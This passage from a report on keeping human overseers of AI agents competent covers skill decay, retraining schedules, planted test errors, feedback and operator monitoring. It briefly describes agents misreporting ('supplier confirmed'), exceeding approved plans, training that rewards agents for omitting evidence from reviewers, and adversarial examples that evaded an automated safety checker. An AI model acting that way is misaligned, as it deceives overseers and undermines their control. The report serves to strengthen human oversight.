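Here *S*(*t*) is the skill after *t* months, measured for instance as the share of difficult test invoices that the clerk gets right unaided. *S*₀ is the score straight after training and *S*∞ the level at which the decline stops. The time constant τ (the Greek letter tau) sets the speed, because after τ months the clerk has lost about 63% of what they will eventually lose. If the firm won't accept a score below some floor *F*, retraining is due after

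*t* = τ ln[(*S*₀ − *S*∞) / (*F* − *S*∞)].

Suppose clerks score 90% after training, their scores would eventually level off at 50%, τ is 12 months, and the floor is 75%. Then *t* = 12 × ln(0.40/0.25), or about 5.6 months. These numbers are illustrative, and the answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Retraining due after |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 5.6 months |
| Skill fades twice as fast (τ = 6 months) | 2.8 months |
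| Skill fades half as fast (τ = 24 months) | 11.3 months |
| The floor is 80% | 3.5 months |
| The floor is 70% | 8.3 months |
| Skill levels off at 60% | 8.3 months |

The firm should choose the floor based on what it needs the clerk to do. A clerk who must take over the whole payment run within an hour needs a higher score than one who can wait until tomorrow. The firm has to measure the other values separately for each skill, since the ability to match part deliveries and the ability to stop an agent may fade at different speeds.

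A large firm could train all its clerks to the same standard, split them randomly into two groups, and test one group after six months and the other after twelve. Until their test, the clerks would supervise agents as usual, because the firm wants to know how fast skill fades in that job, not in complete disuse. Each clerk should take only one delayed test, because taking a test is practice, and the invoices should be new to them but equally difficult.

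Suppose the average score is 90% after training, 74% after six months and 65% after twelve. The ratio of the second drop to the first is *r* = 9/16, so the time constant is τ = −6/ln *r* = 10.4 months. The curve levels off at 0.90 − 0.16/(1 − *r*), or about 53%. Retraining is due after 5.5 months, when the average score falls to 75%.

Suppose the twelve-month group had scored 68% instead, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The estimate of τ would drop to 6.1 months, but retraining would still be due after 5.4 months. The interval hardly changes because the six-month test falls close to the point where clerks reach the floor. A firm that only wants an interval can therefore concentrate its tests around the time it expects clerks to reach the floor and skip the twelve-month group, which also avoids leaving some clerks below the floor for half a year. The exact shape of the curve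 also matters less when tests are near the floor, which helps because real forgetting may not follow this formula.

The calculation describes an average clerk. When the average falls to 75%, perhaps half the clerks are below that level. A clerk with a τ of 8 months, and the other values from the first example, would fall to 75% after 3.8 months. The firm should either choose a shorter interval than the formula gives or test clerks individually.

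With only one clerk, the firm can't estimate a curve. It could test the clerk after three months, then lengthen the interval if the score is comfortably above the floor and shorten it if not. The test needs to be reasonably long. On a test of 20 invoices with a pass mark of 15, a clerk whose true accuracy is 65% would still pass about a quarter of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 85% would fail about one time in fifteen.

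### What nuclear and aviation regulators require

Nuclear power has the most explicit timetable. Section 55.59 of *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires every licensed reactor operator to complete a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months, followed promptly by the next one. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test in which they show they can carry out the necessary actions.

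The standard programme also sets how often operators must practise particular tasks. Every year they must practise starting up and shutting down the reactor and handling emergencies such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. They must practise handling most other faults, including a turbine trip or a stuck control rod, every two years. They can use a simulator for whatever they don't do at the plant. Few operators will ever face a loss of coolant at work, so without the timetable most would get no practice at handling one. The clerk's equivalent might be recalling a payment from the bank, which could easily be the skill the office practises least and needs most urgently. A plant may replace parts of the standard programme with its own if the NRC approves a design based on a systematic analysis of the job.

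Under a separate rule, section 55.53, a power-reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

The regulation gives no scientific reason for choosing 24 months, seven shifts or 40 hours. Good evidence shows that unused skills fade and that practice slows the loss, but the exact numbers seem to come more from custom and administrative judgement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, part of a newer framework for advanced reactors, keeps the maximum of 24 months between examinations but sets no fixed number of shifts. Each plant designs its own programme for keeping operators proficient, subject to the NRC's approval. The older rules may also change,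 since the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists revising them among the agency's current projects.

*Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, at least occasionally for the whole departure and arrival. It notes that pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, and that accident and incident data suggest fading manual skills may be a danger. The captain decides when flying by hand is sensible, taking account of weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

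The FAA's guidance, which is not binding, advises airlines against quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month unless validated scientific evidence supports them. In a survey by Marchi and Corbetta, 70% of lung specialists supported formal rules such as minimum numbers of procedures without AI. Marchi and Corbetta cite the FAA as a regulator that mandates minimum manual flying hours, but the FAA's guidance contradicts this. US rules do require airline pilots to train in certain manoeuvres by hand, including stall recovery and flying without reliable airspeed readings, but they specify tasks rather than hours.

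The FAA also warns that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that a good performance may not reveal their true skill. It suggests less familiar tasks, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the usual aids. It defines manual skill to include working out where the aircraft is and what should happen next, the kind of thinking that deteriorated most among the Boeing 747 pilots. A firm that copies aviation should therefore have the clerk practise deciding what counts as a match, and put much less emphasis on typing speed.

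Neither regulator's timetable transfers directly to an accounts office, because a reactor accident can harm thousands of people and plants have instructors and full simulators. The regulators' combination of methods may be more useful than their numbers: routine practice for common tasks, scheduled practice for rare emergencies, a test that can reveal poor performance, and supervised work after an absence.

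### Retraining after a change or a mistake

A calendar assumes that the need for training builds up gradually. With agents, it can appear overnight.

| Event | What the clerk needs |
|---|---|
| A new model version | The new error pattern, with examples, and a note of which old warnings no longer apply |
| A new tool permission | Practice at spotting misuse of the tool and undoing its effects |
| A near miss | Practice on the same kind of failure, if lack of knowledge or skill contributed |
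| A poor test score | Extra training on the weak area and a new test before resuming that duty |
| A long absence | Some unaided work, a briefing on what has changed and a supervised payment run |

After a model change, the clerk needs an update on the agents more than practice at matching. If the firm reruns its hand-checked invoices on the new version and finds the same kinds of error at about the same rate, a two-line message may be enough. If the errors now involve company names instead of currencies, the clerk should see some examples before approving any more matches. The nuclear rules similarly require operators to know about changes to the plant's design and procedures.

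A new permission can matter more than a new model. Suppose the firm lets the agents that write to suppliers also issue credit notes. The agents may be as accurate as before, but a mistake now changes how much money the firm can collect. The clerk has to know where credit notes appear, how to spot a wrong one and how to cancel it. It makes sense to finish this training before switching the permission on.

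After a near miss, the firm should find the cause before sending anyone on a course. If the clerk approved a forged change because the request didn't show the sender's address, training that clerk leaves the next one with the same problem. If the address was visible and the clerk didn't know what to look for, practice could help. Colleagues may need it too, since they often lack the same knowledge.

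The older nuclear rules require the standard programme to provide accelerated training for operators whose evaluations show they need it. Under the newer rules, an operator who fails or doesn't complete the examination must stop licensed work until they have done any necessary training and passed a retake. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for people who supervise AI agents: operators who miss planted errors would take a break, change tasks or retrain. The right response depends on why the operator missed the error. A clerk who misses a duplicate invoice at the end of a long shift may know what a duplicate looks like and need a break rather than retraining.

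A clerk returning after six months may have lost some matching skill, and the agents may no longer work the way the clerk remembers. The FAA recommends that airlines have a policy for regaining manual skills after both short and long absences. The clerk could work the first payment run alongside a colleague, as a smaller version of the nuclear operator's 40 supervised hours.

Events should trigger training early, but they should not replace regularly scheduled training. If the agents don't change and nothing visibly goes wrong for a year, none of the first three events will occur, yet the clerk's skill may still fall below the minimum.

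### What unaided practice costs

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI agents regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. No trial appears to have tested how well either practice works for operators of agents.

Manual practice takes time. If matching an invoice by hand takes four minutes, 15 invoices take an hour. The clerk may also make more matching errors than the agents do.

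In medicine, doctors who work without AI to maintain their skills may put patients at risk. If AI software raises a clinic's adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, the average in the randomised trials, doctors performing 100 colonoscopies without it would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. A hospital would need a good reason to accept that just to keep its doctors in practice. Simulators let doctors practise without this risk, and 86% of the specialists Marchi and Corbetta surveyed considered simulation important for maintaining competence.

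The harm is easier to limit in accounts work. The clerk can practise on low-value invoices, on closed ones whose correct answer the firm already knows, or on live ones that a colleague checks before payment. The FAA's advice to use quiet periods for manual flying would also suit an office, as long as the clerk sometimes practises at busy times, since the agents may fail then too.

The best option for live work is for the operator to do the task before seeing the agent's answer. The agents match the invoices as usual, but their verdicts stay hidden until the clerk has recorded a decision. The clerk gets practice and immediate feedback, and the firm gets two separate opinions. Rechecking the invoices where they disagree can catch most errors, as long as the clerk and the agents don't tend to make the same ones. This practice takes time but need not lower quality. Mitchell and colleagues recommend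 that operators record their own view first for another reason, to stop the agent's recommendation from anchoring their judgement.

With this method, the clerk may try less hard because they know the agent will provide a second opinion. Matching one invoice at a time also isn't practice for a takeover, when the clerk has to work out what state the agents left everything in. Some practice should therefore happen with the agents switched off.

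Staff may resist retraining and working without the agent. Doing by hand what a machine does faster can feel pointless, and clerks may suspect that the firm is collecting evidence against them. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance. In the survey of lung specialists, 84% saw a need for training sessions without AI, though they may be less willing to give up time for them. It might help to let clerks choose when to practise, within limits, and to lower their targets for the hours they spend practising.

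A possible timetable for the clerk, untested and built on invented figures, could look like this:

| How often | What the clerk does | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Matches 15 live invoices before seeing the agents' answers | 46 |
| Every month | Runs the matching for two hours with the agents off | 24 |
| Every five months | Takes a half-day refresher that starts with a test and includes a rare emergency | about 10 |

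The 5.6-month interval came from an example in which clerks had no regular unaided practice. With weekly practice, a clerk's skill may never reach the floor. If the five-monthly test shows this, the firm could lengthen the interval or cut the weekly practice.

These 80 hours are just under 5% of a clerk's 1,700-hour working year and cost €2,400 at €30 an hour. They would pay for themselves by preventing five €500 errors a year, or one €38,400 theft every 16 years. If the clerk's mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse, the firm could reasonably do much less.

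## Which kinds of feedback keep operators' judgement accurate?

Practice improves the clerk's judgement only if the clerk finds out which decisions were wrong, which often doesn't happen at work. If the clerk pays for 100 bags of cement when only 80 arrived, the supplier has no reason to complain, and the agents have already marked the invoice as matched. If the clerk remembers the payment at all, they will think it was correct.

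Wrong refusals are easier to discover than wrong approvals, because a supplier who doesn't get paid will phone. In the earlier example of 1,000 reviewed actions, the clerk approved 17 wrong ones and refused 27 right ones. If suppliers complain about 25 of those refusals and only 3 of the wrong approvals are discovered, the clerk will hear about being too strict about eight times as often as about being too lenient. The clerk would naturally conclude that they should approve more, even though they already approve 85% of the wrong actions.

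### Reporting outcomes back to the operator

Sometimes another department already knows about the error. The warehouse finds 20 bags missing at the next stock count, or a supplier's monthly statement shows a credit because the firm paid twice. The firm can report the error to the clerk, with the documents as they looked at the time of the decision, so the clerk can see which decision was wrong and what evidence would have shown it.

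Other errors go unnoticed unless the firm looks for them. A colleague could re-match a random sample of approved invoices by hand, without seeing what the agents or the clerk decided. But errors are rare, so small audits find few of them. The clerk in the example approved 970 actions, 17 of them wrong, so an audit of 50 would find fewer than one error on average and have about a 40% chance of finding none. Auditing mostly risky invoices, such as those for part deliveries, would find more, but the firm would still need to check some ordinary ones in case the agents have started making a new kind of mistake.

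The audit should include work that no person saw. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for submarine crews who supervise an AI system that sorts security alerts. The design keeps every alert the system handled alone so that a reviewer can check it later, and it regularly requires the operator to review some cases. It is a concept without test results.

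Feedback should also cover how the clerk reached the decision, because results alone can teach the wrong lesson. One clerk may follow the rule and phone the number on file about new bank details, but still lose money because a dishonest employee of the supplier gives a false answer. Another may approve a change without reading it and be lucky that it was genuine.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

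Even a clerk who gets good feedback will tend to miss errors that rarely occur. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a search task. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The rarity of each kind of target seems to matter as well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. (Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see.)

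People who miss more targets may still be seeing just as well. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good cases from bad ones from the amount of evidence a person wants before objecting. If *H* is the share of errors the clerk catches and *F* the share of good actions the clerk wrongly refuses, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A higher *d*′ means the clerk is better at telling the two kinds of case apart, and a higher *c* means the clerk needs more evidence to object.

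| When errors are | Errors caught (*H*) | Good actions refused (*F*) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 75% | 5% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Rare | 50% | 1% | 2.3 | 1.2 |

In this example, the clerk catches a third fewer errors when errors are rare. The clerk's ability is unchanged, but they have become more reluctant to object, so more lessons on what a bad invoice looks like would not address the cause.

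That reluctance is reasonable only when harmful actions cost little. On a day with 2,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, moving from the first row to the second avoids about 80 needless objections but lets through 2.5 more harmful actions. If each needless objection costs €1 of the clerk's time, the change saves money only if a harmful action costs less than about €32 on average. Most payment errors cost more than that, so the clerk should object to them more readily.

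*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

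They also found that the shift was larger in studies that told people after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. This finding comes from comparing different studies, but some experiments that varied the feedback directly suggest the same effect. In one on road hazards, people became more reluctant to report rare hazards, but only when they received feedback.

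If this carries over from visual search to invoices, a green tick after every harmless approval could make the clerk more inclined to approve. A firm might do better to report each error when it is found and the number of correct decisions monthly. This advice is tentative because only one of the publications tested summaries.

### False threats in airport baggage

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports add false ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener judges the bag as usual and learns afterwards that the threat was false. The system also records the share of false threats that each screener finds. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum share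 must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

These false threats are planted test cases, known errors placed in an operator's work to see whether the operator catches them. They give screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and may also improve detection directly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. Other differences between the airports could explain the higher detection.

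To test the idea in the laboratory, Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among L shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T, and circled the T after each response, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

In further experiments, students searched for both T and O, but every planted target was the same letter. They got no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, without looking at more shapes in total. An accounts office that planted only duplicate invoices should therefore expect little improvement in spotting wrong quantities.

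Planted targets also helped when students received no feedback on them, so Becker and colleagues think they work mainly by making targets seem more common. Students who received feedback found more targets overall (75% versus 68%). But the gap between the groups did not reliably differ between blocks with and without planted targets, so the feedback group may have been better at searching to begin with.

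An office probably couldn't plant enough errors to get the same boost. In the first experiment, the extra displays raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25%. With 10 harmful actions among 2,000, the clerk's firm would have to plant more than 200 errors a day to raise the harmful share to even 10%. Planted errors are more useful there for showing what the clerk misses and letting the clerk learn from it.

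Other research on planted cases is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, but these bursts also increased false alarms. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, false alarms were so rare that the researchers couldn't calculate *d*′, so they can't be sure that the students became better at telling targets from non-targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case.

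### What goes wrong in practice

Screeners can learn to recognise planted threats as fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from a European airport. The screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic, for instance because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. They considered 65% of threats placed on loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of threats inside a bag. Screeners at that airport found 88% of the planted threats on average, but they would probably find fewer real ones. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who find more planted threats also do better in a certification test.

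Testing programmes also need maintenance. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at US airports. It found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no results from planted images in the 2013 fiscal year. Some new X-ray machines had run for long periods with the image-planting feature switched off because of incompatible software.

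The TSA also sends testers carrying hidden prohibited items through checkpoints. When a contractor ran these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local TSA staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted, officials said it was hard to find testers screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after headquarters discussed the results with the airports.

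### Planting errors in an agent's work

A planted invoice might charge for 100 bags when the delivery note shows 80, with the agents' usual "matched" beside it. Planted invoices have to look like the agents' other work. If they all arrive on Tuesdays from suppliers the clerk has never heard of, the clerk will learn to check new suppliers on Tuesdays. Asking clerks, after they have objected to an invoice, whether they think the error was planted is one way to check whether planted invoices stand out. If clerks can usually tell, the results are weak evidence of how well they catch real errors.

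The firm must also ensure that a missed test does no harm. The payment software should block planted invoices from reaching the bank, and someone other than the clerk should keep a list of them and remove them afterwards. Clerks should know that the firm plants errors, but that they must treat every suspicious invoice as real. Otherwise, they might dismiss an actual fraud as a test.

As soon as the clerk has decided, the software should reveal the error and show where the evidence was. The firm should plant every kind of error it cares about and add some correct invoices that look odd, so that a clerk can't score well by flagging everything. It also needs to keep updating its test invoices. The TSA replaces test images that nearly everyone finds, and checks whether those that many screeners miss are unrealistically difficult.

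Results from planted errors are too imprecise to judge individual clerks quickly. A clerk who catches 15 of 20 planted errors has a long-run catch rate between about 53% and 89%, at the 95% confidence level. At two planted errors a week, that test takes ten weeks. After 75 catches out of 100, the range is still 66% to 82%. If the firm retrained everyone who caught fewer than 15 out of 20, it would retrain about one in five clerks whose true rate was 80%. It can learn more, sooner, by pooling several clerks' results to see which kinds of error they all tend to miss.

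### A warning from phishing tests

Many firms already plant test cases in employees' email. They send fake phishing messages, which imitate attempts to steal passwords or money, and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks on one. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this in an eight-month randomised experiment, with ten fake phishing campaigns and more than 19,500 employees of a large US health system.

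Researchers concluded that the phishing training offered limited value. It reduced failures by just 1.7%, according to Witts in *Phishing Training Falls Short*. About 75% of people spent a minute or less on the lesson, and a third closed the page without engaging with it, according to the news site HR Dive. The annual security course didn't make a significant difference either.

Operators of agents might benefit more than the employees in the phishing experiment, because checking is part of their job rather than an interruption to it. But that experiment is much larger and closer to office life than the letter-search studies, so a firm should expect modest effects until it has measured its own. The frequency of planted items may explain part of the difference in results. One test every three or four weeks can hardly make phishing seem common, whereas the students in Becker and colleagues'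 study saw a planted target in every sixth display.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training worked as well when employees received it later, under less time pressure, as when they received it immediately. It also found that rewards did not help and that the training could leave employees overconfident. For the clerk, an immediate one-line correction and a proper discussion at the end of the week may be enough.

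A badly chosen test can damage trust. SC Media's *Canadian healthcare organization apologizes for insensitive phishing test* (2026) reports that a Canadian health authority apologised in June 2026 for a fake phishing email that offered staff an extra paid day off. The email arrived while staff were busy introducing new software, and the nurses' union pointed out that its members already struggled to get time off. An accounts office could make a similar mistake by testing a clerk with a fake notice about their own wages.

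### Debriefs

A debrief is a structured conversation in which people work out what happened, why, and what they will do differently. Unlike a score, it can explain why an operator missed an error.

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person or team with a debrief would score at about the 75th percentile of those without one. A later meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur (2021) found a similar improvement of 0.79 standard deviations. These effects are much larger than in the phishing experiment, but many of the studies took place in training or simulations. They don't show that a debrief about one agent's mistake helps an operator catch a different mistake months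 later.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs worked better when their focus matched the goal, so a firm that wants to improve one clerk's checking should discuss that clerk's decisions and not just how the team works together. Structure and a facilitator also seemed to help. After a wrongly approved invoice, fifteen minutes might be enough for these questions:

- What did you see at the time, and what did you expect the agents to have done?
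- Which document showed the error, and how much work would it have taken to open it?
- What made the invoice look acceptable?
- What should you, the firm or the agents' developer change?

The trainer should save the agents' log and the screen as the clerk saw it, because the error will look obvious to anyone who already knows about it. Discussing errors the clerk caught is also useful, because it shows which clues worked, and clerks who discuss only their failures may stop volunteering those failures.

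### Reports from operators

Operators often notice problems that managers and developers can't see. The clerk might know that the agents write "supplier confirmed" when a supplier has only sent an automatic reply. But reporting this may mean admitting to approving a dozen requests with that note.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report hazards and their own mistakes. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report. US rules bar the FAA from using the reports to penalise people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still put the violation on record, but it generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional, the person reported it within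 ten days and they had no violation in the previous five years.

When a report describes a hazard, NASA's analysts warn the organisations that can fix it. They also publish a newsletter and a searchable database. The reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. A rise in reports might mean that there are more hazards or that people are more willing to report them.

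A similar system for agents should let operators report at least the following:

- an agent that did something wrong or exceeded its authority, even if nobody lost money;
- a summary that left out or misrepresented something important;
- an approval the operator now regrets;
- a control that didn't work, such as a hold button the payment run ignored;
- pressure to approve faster than the operator can check.

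When an operator reports a problem, the software can attach the log, the agent's version and the screen the operator saw, so reporting takes a minute or two. Problems with the agent should go to its developer, and problems with targets or staffing should go to a manager. The developer doesn't need to know who made the report.

Removing names won't protect the clerk in a small office, since everyone knows who handles the invoices. The firm would need a written rule that managers may not use a report to discipline the person who made it, with exceptions for deliberate wrongdoing and crime. It could also have someone outside the clerk's line of management receive the reports.

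Operators will stop reporting problems if nothing seems to come of it. The clerk should get an acknowledgement within a few days and later a decision with a reason, even if the decision is to change nothing. If the developer fixes the "supplier confirmed" wording, the clerk should be told which version contains the fix and whether they can stop checking for the problem. This information should also go in the written briefing on the agents' limits, because colleagues who never reported the problem may have been checking for it too.

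### When approvals train the agent

The clerk may also be giving developers feedback without meaning to. Developers commonly train AI models on people's reactions to their output, and they often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users reject their work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this can create a feedback loop in which tired operators approve whatever reads smoothly, and training on those approvals rewards agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Operators then find it even harder to notice problems.

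This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the quantity on 100 invoices differs from the delivery note. In 60 cases the rest of the goods came on a second lorry, and in the other 40 the invoice is wrong. One agent points out the difference each time, while another writes "matched". A careful clerk opens every delivery note, but a tired clerk opens one only when the agent mentions a difference.

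| Clerk | Approvals for the agent that reports the difference | Approvals for the agent that writes "matched" |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Tired | 60 | 100 |

The agents score the same with the careful clerk, but the agent that hides the difference scores much better with the tired one, although it is no more accurate. If a developer used those approvals as a reward, training would favour leaving out the evidence the clerk needs.

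Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as possible but do not measure it. The clerk's approvals can't cause it if the developer never trains on them, and it should be weaker if other signals count for more, such as whether a payment turned out to be correct. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly use AI systems instead of people to rate output, and see this as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will correct agents. However, it would also reduce the influence of careless human approvals.

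They say developers should use approvals for training only if they check them against independent measures of how well people are supervising. Planted errors could provide such a measure. If clerks approve most of the planted errors in a certain kind of request, the developer has good reason to discard their other approvals of such requests. Audited outcomes would be a better reward than approvals, but they are slower and more expensive to collect.

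### Monitoring the operator

Planted errors are one way to monitor operators. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how quickly people review an agent's work, how often they disagree with it and whether they ask for more information when more is at stake. Software can collect these figures constantly and cheaply, but a worrying figure can have an innocent explanation, and operators can easily game all three measures.

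| Measure | Possible warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per review | It falls while approvals stay the same | The clerk has become faster | Leave the request open and do something else |
| Refusal rate | It falls over a shift or over several months | The agents have improved | Refuse a few harmless requests |
| Requests for evidence | They don't increase with the amount of money | The request already includes the evidence | Open documents without reading them |

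Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the two main risks of this monitoring. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could later use the data to decide promotions. It is also subject to Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people have to meet it as a target. If the firm required at least 30 seconds per approval, every clerk would soon take 30 seconds, and the figure would no longer show who was paying attention.

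Being watched might make people a little more careful, but probably not about rare errors in particular. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people as they searched led them to find more targets overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. Close monitoring could also discourage the honest reports and debriefs that explain why an error happened.

A firm can reduce these risks by treating review times and refusal rates only as a reason to look more closely. If the clerk's review time halves in a month, the firm could plant a few more errors or audit more approvals before drawing any conclusion. The clerk should see the figures first, and the firm should agree with staff on who else may see them, how they may be used and when they will be deleted. Airport screeners can lose the right to work at the X-ray machine because of their scores, but they see enough planted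 threats for those scores to be meaningful. The clerk sees only 20 planted errors in ten weeks, which is too few, so the firm should keep the results out of pay and appraisals.

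## When is changing the job better than training the operator?

Suppose planted errors show that all the firm's clerks, even the best, keep approving the same kind of bad request. The firm could send them on another course or change the job so that less depends on someone noticing the error. To find out which is more promising, a trainer can give the clerks the missed requests again, mixed with good ones, one at a time and with no deadline. Clerks who still miss the errors probably need training. Clerks who now find them easily already know enough, and the firm should look at their working conditions.

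### The ceiling on training

The main evidence that training has limits is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They found that neither simple practice nor instruction cured these problems, even in experts, and that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Training can change what operators know, but it doesn't remove those other tasks.

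Training can still reduce these errors, but a firm shouldn't expect it to eliminate them. In the Berlin experiments, which Manzey also worked on, people who had experienced an aid's failures checked it more.

Training can't give operators more time, either. A clerk who spent 30 seconds reviewing each of the agents' 2,000 daily actions would need almost 17 hours a day.

### Handing routine checks to a machine

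An automated check may do better than a person at approving routine commands, as it did in the study of 1,053 testers. Anthropic also compared the two in real use by having a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker.

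That comparison is weaker than it looks because users chose how to work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's blog, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each step by hand when his work touches production systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that can cause serious harm.

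The checker also misses some cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples designed to get past it. The checker missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward.

An accounts office may not need an AI checker for much of this. Ordinary software can compare the currency on an invoice with that on the purchase order, or block payments to a new bank account until someone has recorded a phone call to the supplier. Fatigue doesn't affect these checks, and neither do the agent's misunderstandings, as long as the checks use the original documents instead of the agent's summary. Like alerts, however, they catch only problems that somebody anticipated.

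The person then handles only the exceptions and the highest-stakes decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Manual approval also resumes after Anthropic's checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divides oversight into steering an agent beforehand, monitoring it as it works and auditing it afterwards. Steering includes setting the agent's task, constraints and permissions. If software did more of the monitoring, the clerk could spend more time steering and auditing the agents. The clerk would still need to know the job well, because the cases that reach a person would be harder on average.

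### Fewer and larger decisions

A firm can also ask the clerk to decide less often. Suppose the clerk has 200 minutes a day to approve 2,000 actions, or six seconds for each. If 1,700 are look-ups and drafts that need no approval, and ordinary software can check another 260, the clerk has five minutes for each of the remaining 40.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend two ways to do this. The firm can specify what an agent may do without approval, and the agent can finish a logical unit of work before presenting all its changes together. The clerk might then see every proposed change for one supplier on a single page, and notice that a new bank account and shorter payment terms arrived in the same week. For payments, the clerk has to see the batch before the firm sends the money.

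The best evidence for asking supervisors to make larger decisions is that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single permission requests. But an agent may do things outside the plan it was approved to carry out, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. For example, if a clerk approves a plan to "write to suppliers about missing documents", the agent may also accept new payment terms that the clerk never approved.

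It may be safer to take away the agent's permission. The clerk could enter all new bank details, which might be only a few a week, and the firm could hold any outgoing message about terms or prices until the clerk has read it. Some users of Anthropic's checker have done something similar. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set it not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

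### Asking for the operator's view first

Another redesign makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by asking 199 people to choose which ingredients to replace in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. In one version, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In a second, they saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, and in a third, they had to wait for it.

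These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a firm can't assume that every clerk will gain equally.

The task was short and the participants had no job to get done, so applying the result to agents is an extrapolation. Clerks who dislike the extra step and face it hundreds of times a day will probably find a way around it, such as always entering "looks fine" first, so it makes more sense to reserve the step for the 40 decisions that matter. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking the operator questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change their mind. Clerks could also answer these without thinking, so the firm should use planted errors to test whether the questions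 help.

### Breaks, roles and authority

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts that divide long-running work among several people, but they have not tested these measures on people who supervise agents. Mackworth's clock experiment gives a reason to expect breaks to help with long, uneventful watching. Breaks would do less for routine approvals, where tiredness is only part of the problem.

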